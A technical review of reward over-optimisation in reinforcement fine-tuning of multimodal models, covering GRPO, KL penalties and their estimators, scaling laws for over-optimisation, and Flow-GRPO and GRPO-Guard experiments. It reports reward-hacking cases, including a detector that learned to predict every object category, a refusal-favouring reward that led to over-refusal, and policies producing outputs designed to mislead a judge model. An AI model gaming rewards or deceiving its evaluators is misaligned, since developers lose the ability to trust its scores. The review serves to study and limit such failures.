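# Reward over-optimisation in reinforcement fine-tuning of multimodal models, and KL-based ways of limiting it

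## What reinforcement fine-tuning rewards, and what the KL penalty does

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model further after its initial training. The model produces several outputs for each prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers therefore need a way to score outputs, but not worked answers for the model to imitate. The method is best known for its use in language models that solve mathematics and coding problems, and researchers have since applied it to models that read or generate images.

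The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the developers want, and it usually captures that goal only in part. Training against it for long enough can raise the score while the outputs get worse. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement fine-tuning. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

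Most of the experiments concern vision-language models and image generators. A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and generates text, such as the coordinates of a box around an object. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An image generator makes an image from a text prompt. The generators discussed here are mostly diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps.

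In reinforcement learning, each of these models is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Flow-matching models need an adjustment before this description is useful, because their denoising steps are deterministic. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. Each step then has a probability, so the training algorithm can treat it much as it treats a token.

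### Rules and learned reward models

A rule-based reward compares the output with a known answer by a fixed formula. For locating objects, the usual formula is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for a box that misses entirely to 1 for a perfect match. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used IoU to train a vision-language model to find the object that a phrase describes. For images with several objects, *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) averaged IoU over all the boxes in the answer and added two terms to the reward. One favours high stated confidence on matched boxes and low confidence on unmatched ones, and the other rewards following the required format.

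Rule-based rewards for image generators need software to inspect the picture first. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, an object detector counts the objects, and the reward is 1 − |N − n|/N, where N is the number in the prompt and n the number in the image. An image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For text in the image, the reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the text, divided by its intended length, and it cannot fall below zero. A ten-letter sign with one wrong letter scores 0.9.

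Qualities such as beauty have no such formula, so developers use learned reward models. PickScore, which Flow-GRPO also uses, is trained on a large set of human choices between two images made from the same prompt. It gives an image a single score that reflects both visual quality and fit to the prompt. Developers can also use an existing vision-language model as a judge.

Both kinds of reward capture only part of the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward for a given output, and traces it to different causes in the two cases. A learned reward model reduces many context-dependent judgements to one number. Its scores are also least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data, which strong optimisation tends to produce. A rule is exact about what it checks but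 covers nothing else, so a rule that only counts objects gives full marks to an image of four blurred giraffes when the prompt asks for four giraffes.

The detection experiments in VLM-R1 show how easily a reward rule that looks sound can fail. The prompt named several categories of object, some of which were not in the image, and the reward was mean average precision, the standard score for object detection. The standard evaluation code ignores any category that does not appear in the image's true annotations. Boxes for absent objects therefore did not lower the reward, and the model learned to predict every category on the list. On a test set drawn from the COCO image collection, where all 80 categories counted, the score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after it. Shen and colleagues then changed the reward by multiplying it by the number of true boxes divided by the number of predicted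 boxes, capped at 1. With this change, the same model reached 21.1.

A learned judge can fail even more completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave an agent a reward of 1 when it classified the agent's assembly task as complete, and it often did so too early. The predicted reward rose over training, but the agent never completed the task.

### One step of GRPO

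Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only mathematics model. A step begins by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath and 8 in VLM-R1. The reward function scores each one. The algorithm then converts the scores into advantages, which express how much better each output did than the rest of its group:

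A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first image more likely and the last one less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically of similar size to the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute and memory that network would need. If every output in a group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the update for that prompt.

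The size of the change comes from a probability ratio, ρ, which is the probability of the output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of an output with a positive advantage improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the first term is flat, and a further increase gains nothing. For outputs with a negative advantage, the flat region starts when ρ has fallen to 0.8. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Text models apply the formula token by token, with every token taking the advantage of its whole output, and image generators apply it denoising step by denoising step.

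Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that produced the latest samples, which the algorithm continually replaces. The penalty instead limits how far it moves from the reference model, which stays fixed for a whole run or, in DeepSeekMath's iterative version, for a long stretch of one. Under clipping alone, small changes can therefore compound into a large one without any single round breaking the limit. For example, an output that starts at a probability of 0.01 and grows by 20% a round passes 0.9 after 25 rounds. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that when every update uses fresh samples, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clipping limits have no effect. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect there and only the penalty restrained the policy.

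Developers of text models have recently moved away from penalising drift from a reference model. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that the 2026 recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi have no such penalty, and that developers now focus on limiting drift from the sampling policy. Part of his reasoning is that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. That may well hold for a mathematics answer with one correct value, but the VLM-R1 detection reward also came from a program checking against known answers, and it was easy to exploit.

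### Measuring distance from the reference model

KL divergence is not symmetric, so it matters which distribution comes first. Write p for the policy, q for the reference model and y for an output. The two directions are

reverse KL: KL(p ‖ q) = average of log p(y)/q(y), over outputs sampled from the policy

forward KL: KL(q ‖ p) = average of log q(y)/p(y), over outputs sampled from the reference model

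Reverse KL discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes forward KL as penalising the policy for giving too little probability to outputs the reference model supports. Suppose the reference model gives a normal answer with probability 0.99 and an exploit, an output that earns a high score without doing the task, with probability 0.01. If the policy moves to an even split between them, the reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. If the policy switches entirely to the exploit, the reverse KL rises only to 4.6, while the forward KL becomes infinite because the normal answer now has zero probability. The standard penalised objective uses reverse KL, so its penalty stays finite even when the policy produces only the exploit.

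Nobody can compute the average over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from the tokens the policy has just sampled. The simplest estimate is log p/q for each token. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single token. DeepSeekMath uses a different estimator, which the literature often labels K3:

u − 1 − log u, where u = q(token) / p(token)

This estimate is never negative. It is also correct on average, because u averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy. The u − 1 part therefore averages zero, leaving the average of −log u, which is the reverse KL. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, u is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. Image generators with added noise don't need to estimate the KL from samples, since the KL of each denoising step has an exact formula.

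A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. GRPO places the estimator directly in the loss, so automatic differentiation ignores that the sampled tokens also depend on the policy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that, for text models, the resulting update does not optimise the reverse-KL objective as written. Their formula weights each token's contribution by u, which converts an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the reference model's. GRPO's penalty therefore has the gradient of the forward KL at each token position, even though the logged number estimates the reverse KL. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about direction, although it swaps the usual meanings of "forward" and "reverse".

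Shah and colleagues measured the effect of this discrepancy by training two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable with GRPO's arrangement, but subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward, which does give the correct gradient, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

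Setting GRPO's particulars aside, the standard objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. It has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Written as one average over the policy's own outputs, the objective is

J(p) = −β · average of [ log p(y) − log q(y) − r(y)/β ]

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of q(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Dividing that product by its sum over all outputs, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

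t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting t into the objective gives

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ t)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore t, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Any other policy's objective value is lower than t's by exactly β times its KL divergence from t. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity.

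Z cancels when one compares two outputs, a and b, which leaves a simple formula for the odds between them:

t(a)/t(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose the earlier exploit, with base probability 0.01, earns a reward of 2 and the normal answer earns 1. At β = 0.5, the exploit's base odds of 1 to 99 grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, which makes its optimal probability about 7%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 99%. The two outputs are equally likely when β is roughly 0.22. A β that keeps an exploit rare at one reward gap can let it dominate when the gap is a few times larger.

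The formula also shows that the protection comes from an exploit's rarity in the reference model. Each tenfold drop in the exploit's probability under that model offsets a reward advantage of about 2.3β. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million would stay near 2% even at β = 0.1. The formula doesn't include true quality, so the penalty holds back a rare but excellent answer just as strongly as a rare exploit. It also offers little resistance to an exploit that the reference model already produces often.

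Real training runs depart from this optimum in several ways. Many stop long before reaching it. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a reward gap of 1 can become 2 or 10 depending on the group. As a result, a β of 0.04 in one experiment is not comparable with 0.04 in another. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* finds that GRPO's normalisation and penalty lead to a different optimum from the exponential one. Changing only the direction of the KL can also change the optimum substantially. In the two-output example, a forward KL penalty at β = 0.5 gives the exploit a probability of about 51% instead of 7%.

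The same exponential solution holds in principle for diffusion models, as *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) sets out. But the KL between two models' distributions of finished images is intractable, so practitioners commonly penalise the divergence over the whole denoising path, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. This can penalise a policy for reaching the same images through a different denoising path.

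### Three failures that papers often run together

The Flow-GRPO experiments contain a clear case of over-optimisation. Without the KL penalty, training on rules for object counts, colours and positions raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark of such prompts, from 0.63 to 0.95. However, the score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, GenEval also reached 0.95 and DeQA was 4.01. DeQA was not part of the reward, so it could be used as a held-out measure to check whether a gain was real.

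Diversity collapse is a different failure, in which outputs for the same prompt become nearly identical whether or not their quality falls. When Liu and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore without the penalty, DeQA ended at 4.16, slightly above its starting value, but different random seeds gave almost the same picture. They call this reward hacking too, and they report that the penalty prevented it. The held-out quality score had not fallen, however, so this run is evidence about variety rather than about over-optimisation as defined here. (They add that PickScore probably overlaps with their quality measures, which leaves some room for a decline that those measures would miss.)

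The penalty is also a less dependable remedy for lost variety than the result suggests. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes the model towards a single output, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The odds formula also implies that two outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model, so a correct but unusual answer never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated on few outputs, whichever direction of KL is used. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical result in text-only models, where accuracy on a single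 attempt often improves while the chance of success over many attempts gets worse.

In training collapse, the proxy reward falls and learning breaks down. Liu and colleagues saw this happen without any reward exploit when they injected too much noise into the denoising steps. The images degraded and the reward dropped to zero. A badly implemented KL penalty can have a similar effect, at least in text models. Shah and colleagues observed collapse when they put the K3 estimator in the reward instead of the loss, and instability when they put the simple log-ratio in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero and adds only noise.

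A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Lambert describes a text-only agent for which a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the developers set β to zero in the final recipe. That trade-off concerns stability and does not show whether the reward was worth maximising. Training collapse can be detected from a curve of the proxy reward alone, but detecting diversity collapse requires several outputs per prompt, and detecting over-optimisation requires a held-out measure that does not share the proxy's flaws.

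## Measuring over-optimisation against a stand-in for the true goal

The ideal held-out measure is the true goal, but for most tasks, measuring it would mean paying people to judge thousands of outputs at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Their experiment used only text, but later work adopted much of their vocabulary, including the term "over-optimisation".

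Gao and colleagues called the large model, which had 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model, shifting the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

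They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero except in the runs that tested the penalty.

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 had a higher gold score than "A sponge". The pattern becomes clear only in averages over many prompts.

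### The curves and their peak

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d, the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the initial policy, and fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are positive constants that differ between the two methods. (The paper writes them as α and β, but its β is not the penalty coefficient.) The term with a describes the early gains, and the term with b describes the losses that eventually outweigh them.

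For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n = 60,000, at about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve is less secure, because they chose it when the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

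The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve lies where its slope is zero:

a − b · log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting d* into the curve gives a peak gold score of b · d*. The score returns to its starting level when log d = a/b, at e times the peak distance. Since the KL divergence is d², the entire gain is gone once the divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

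Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gold score then peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, a divergence of 7.4 nats, and falls back to its starting value at 55 nats. If b is 0.4 instead, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats, and the gain lasts until 148 nats. A modest reduction in b therefore allows much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

In the reinforcement-learning runs, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a stayed nearly the same. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data, so they interpret the fall as a gain in robustness. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which its gold score peaked or the gap between its proxy and gold scores.

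Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave better gold scores, but a and b didn't follow trends as clean as those for model size. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, whereas using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe divergence for one method is weak evidence of what is safe for the other. Even within one method, KL is an imperfect guide to harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score, and that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour. A KL penalty would be large in the first case and small in the second.

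### The KL penalty as early stopping

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several penalty strengths. When they plotted gold score against KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. They called the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". In the example with b = 0.4, a penalty that held the policy at 20 nats would reach the peak score of 1.79. Saving a copy of the model as an unpenalised run passed 20 nats would give the same score, and no penalty would give a higher one.

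At a given divergence from the reference model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between the two was wider than without the penalty. The exponential solution predicts the higher proxy score, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO limited each policy's distance from a recent version of itself, which also slowed its drift from the initial model. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

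The finding was influential despite the warning. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an early paper on image generators, cited it when suggesting that KL penalties may be empirically equivalent to early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists the finding among the reasons developers have dropped the penalty when training recent text models on rule-based rewards.

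Later text-only experiments support part of it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with GRPO and newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied the gold scores, and a 14-billion-parameter judge trained on those scores supplied the reward. Over-optimisation occurred at all four values of β they tried between 0.001 and 0.1, and at zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall when training directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

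The claim that the penalty is only a form of early stopping has less support. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow instructions and stopped every run early according to its win rate against reference answers. If the penalty only stopped training sooner, it should not have improved these results, but a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 52.8% with the penalty and 44.2% without it. Two smaller models also did better with the penalty. An experiment on image generators likewise found that the penalty and early stopping are not equivalent.

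In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model periodically to the current policy. For a 1-billion-parameter model, these resets gave higher gold scores at the same distance from the initial model than any fixed β they tried. The model's win rate was 78.1% with resets, against 62.2% for standard GRPO with a fixed penalty. One of the four models they tested did no better with resets. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same optimum as a single run with a smaller β, but lowering β didn't reproduce the benefit, so the path that training takes seems to matter as well as the optimum.

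### How much divergence the data can support

The 2022 curves left a practical question open: how far should a policy move from its reference model, given the number of comparisons behind the reward model? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the policy may diverge from its base by at most K nats on average. Under these assumptions, the average gain in gold reward satisfies

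gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The bound combines two separate limits. For the first, a standard inequality relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them, and gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit applies however good the reward model is.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

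Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the divergence budget K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, for example, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9. Increasing the number of comparisons to a million adds only about 2.3 nats to the budget, for a total of about 9.9, and raises the maximum gain to 4.5.

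This fills the gap in the 2022 fits, which had no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when they added noise to the preference labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is close to a straight line in log M over this range. With the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when the labels were noise-free.

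The result is better evidence for slow growth with data than for a particular KL budget, because the fits concern the height of the peak, while the rule for setting K comes from the theory. The bound also levels off instead of turning down, so it doesn't predict how quickly the gold score falls once the policy is over-optimised. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the exponential optimum, and didn't train any policies. Since reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments, a budget of 8 or 10 nats could be far too small for a real training run.

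### Held-out measures in multimodal experiments

Multimodal experiments rarely have a gold model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger vision-language model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the results but was not used in this training. For the smallest policy, with 2 billion parameters, the proxy reward rose while the judge's rating fell by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of that policy's outputs as reward hacking.

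This setup can detect over-optimisation, but it differs from the 2022 design. In that design, the gold model defined the truth and labelled the proxy's training data, so every gap between the two scores was an error by the proxy. In this setup, the reward was a hand-written rule, and the judge can be wrong about what is in an image. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is "not a perfect ground truth" and that their hacking rates may reflect its biases.

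For image generators, the usual stand-in for the true goal is a set of automatic scores not used in training. *PRDP* (2024) trained a generator on an aesthetic score and checked it with PickScore and HPSv2, two learned models of human preference. Unlike the aesthetic score, both take the prompt into account, so they could show when the images stopped matching the prompts. This happened with a weak KL penalty, and a stronger one reduced the problem.

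Many of these scores share flaws, however. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that widely used image rewards all fail to penalise structural artifacts. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), PickScore and two versions of HPS tend to give higher scores to more attractive faces. A generator trained on PickScore could therefore improve its HPS score just by making faces more attractive. ImageReward, another preference model, was less affected, but *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that ImageReward and HPS both generally rank images of White people highest.

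Even a gold model can fail in this way. In the text-only experiments with gpt-oss-120b, when policies were trained against judges that reason before scoring, some earned high gold scores with outputs designed to mislead a judge. The same outputs did well on a separate benchmark that used a different judge model. When the proxy reward and a held-out score both rise, the outputs may have improved, or they may be exploiting a weakness shared by both scores.

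## Image generators trained with and without the penalty

In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image generator, on three different rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. In the GenEval runs, image quality fell sharply without the penalty and barely changed with it.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A flow-matching model learns from mixtures of images and noise. For an image x₀ and noise x₁, the mixture at time t is (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, so t = 0 is the image and t = 1 is pure noise. The network is given a mixture and predicts its velocity, x₁ − x₀, which points from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

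Reinforcement learning treats each of these steps as a decision. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. The ordinary sampler allows only one action in each state, so training can explore only by varying the initial noise.

Liu and colleagues therefore made each step random:

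next image = μ + σ√Δt · ε

Here Δt is the length of the step, ε is standard normal noise and μ is a mean computed from the current image and the predicted velocity. The mean corrects for the added noise, so the distribution of images stays unchanged. The noise level is σ = a√(t/(1 − t)), with a set to 0.7. At a = 0.1 the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly.

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution. Given the same noisy image, the policy and the reference model have the same variance and differ only in their means. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. Since the means differ only through the predicted velocities v, this becomes

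KL = (Δt/2) · ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² · ‖v − v_ref‖²

The penalty is therefore a scaled squared difference between two network outputs, with no sampling error at a given noisy image. With a = 0.7, the scaling factor is about 1.6 · Δt · (1 − t)/t. The same change in velocity is penalised 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so the penalty constrains the late steps, which refine details, far more than the early ones.

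Generating images takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and 40 in testing. The 10-step images had shifted colours and blurred details, but GRPO relies only on which images in a group are better than others. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward.

### Results for three rewards

The table shows the score each run optimised and three held-out measures on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts. DeQA rates visual quality, ImageReward is a learned model of human preference, and the aesthetic score is a simple predictor of beauty.

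| Reward | KL penalty | Reward score, before → after | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
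| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

Both rule-based rewards led to over-optimisation without the penalty. On GenEval, ImageReward fell by half while the model learned to place objects almost perfectly. With the penalty, ImageReward rose above its starting value. The text-rendering reward did less damage, and the penalty prevented most of it while lowering accuracy by one point. Even with the penalty, the aesthetic score fell slightly on both tasks.

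The PickScore run without the penalty is the one with the diversity collapse described earlier. The PickScore runs still look harmless in this table because its measures all score one image at a time, which can't reveal a loss of variety.

The GenEval model trained with the penalty also did well on tests it had not trained for. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 classes of object and tested on 20 others, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on prompts for two to four objects, accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. These gains make it unlikely that the model had merely learned to exploit the object detector on familiar prompts.

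In an earlier experiment, *PRDP* used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and an aesthetic score that ignored the prompt as the reward. DDPO, an older algorithm run without a penalty, ended up producing similar images for all the prompts. PRDP's own penalised method kept the images matched to the prompts, although the two methods differ in more than the penalty.

### Early stopping and the cost of the penalty

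Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". They base this on the learning curves, where the penalised runs climb more slowly but reach the same reward with image quality intact. The final scores alone can't establish the conclusion, since an unpenalised run might reach 0.95 before most of the damage occurs.

The image and text-only experiments held different quantities constant, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the text-only finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence from the initial model and found that the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold score unchanged. At the same proxy reward, the penalised policy has therefore drifted less. Once the gold score is past its peak, less drift means a higher gold score, as in the image experiments.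 Liu and colleagues did not report quality against divergence, so both findings could hold.

How useful the penalty is depends on the reward. A correct count of giraffes is part of what the user asked for, so reaching 0.95 on GenEval with less drift is a gain. A higher score from a flawed reward model may not mean better images.

The penalty's weight, β, also needs tuning. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. They acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

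Some developers leave out the penalty because it slows training. DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image and video generators, has no KL term and instead starts all the images in a group from the same noise. *iADD* (2026) tested its own training method with and without a penalty, comparing diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. The penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the penalised version did worse than the unpenalised one in these comparisons. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty selectively, on the grounds that many high rewards are deserved.

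### Why clipping fails in flow-matching models

A run without a KL penalty still has GRPO's clipping, which should stop any update from moving the policy too far from the one that generated the samples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in flow-matching models it does this for only half of the updates. Their explanation follows from the formula for the probability ratio ρ. If Δμ is the difference between the old and new means at a denoising step, then

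log ρ = −‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt) − Δμ·ε/(σ√Δt)

The first term is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new policies at that step, so it is never positive. The second term averages zero. The typical ratio is therefore below 1, and it falls further as the policies diverge.

Wang and colleagues counted the clipped updates in Flow-GRPO and found that no ratio exceeded the upper limit, which restrains outputs with positive advantages, at any denoising step. Clipping therefore never stopped training from raising the probability of high-scoring images too far. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, all at the final step, because the spread of the ratio also depends on the noise level and is widest where there is little noise.

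GRPO-Guard's correction, RatioNorm, adds the missing term ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt) back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by σ√Δt. This leaves −Δμ·ε, which is centred on zero and no longer depends directly on the noise schedule. GRPO-Guard also reweights the denoising steps, because gradient size varied about 20-fold between steps in Flow-GRPO. Together, the two changes cut this variation to about 2.5-fold.

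Wang and colleagues compared GRPO-Guard with the uncorrected algorithms, all without a KL penalty. Their "gold score" is the average of three learned preference models, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the model before training scores 1. Despite its name, the score only combines held-out measures, all of which could miss the same visual artefacts.

| Model and reward | Proxy, uncorrected | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, uncorrected | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
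|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The uncorrected algorithm is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev. At nearly equal proxy scores, GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score every time. Human judges also clearly preferred the quality of its images in separate comparisons of 100 image pairs for GenEval and for text rendering. But in the first row, GRPO-Guard only reduced the loss from 16% to 11%.

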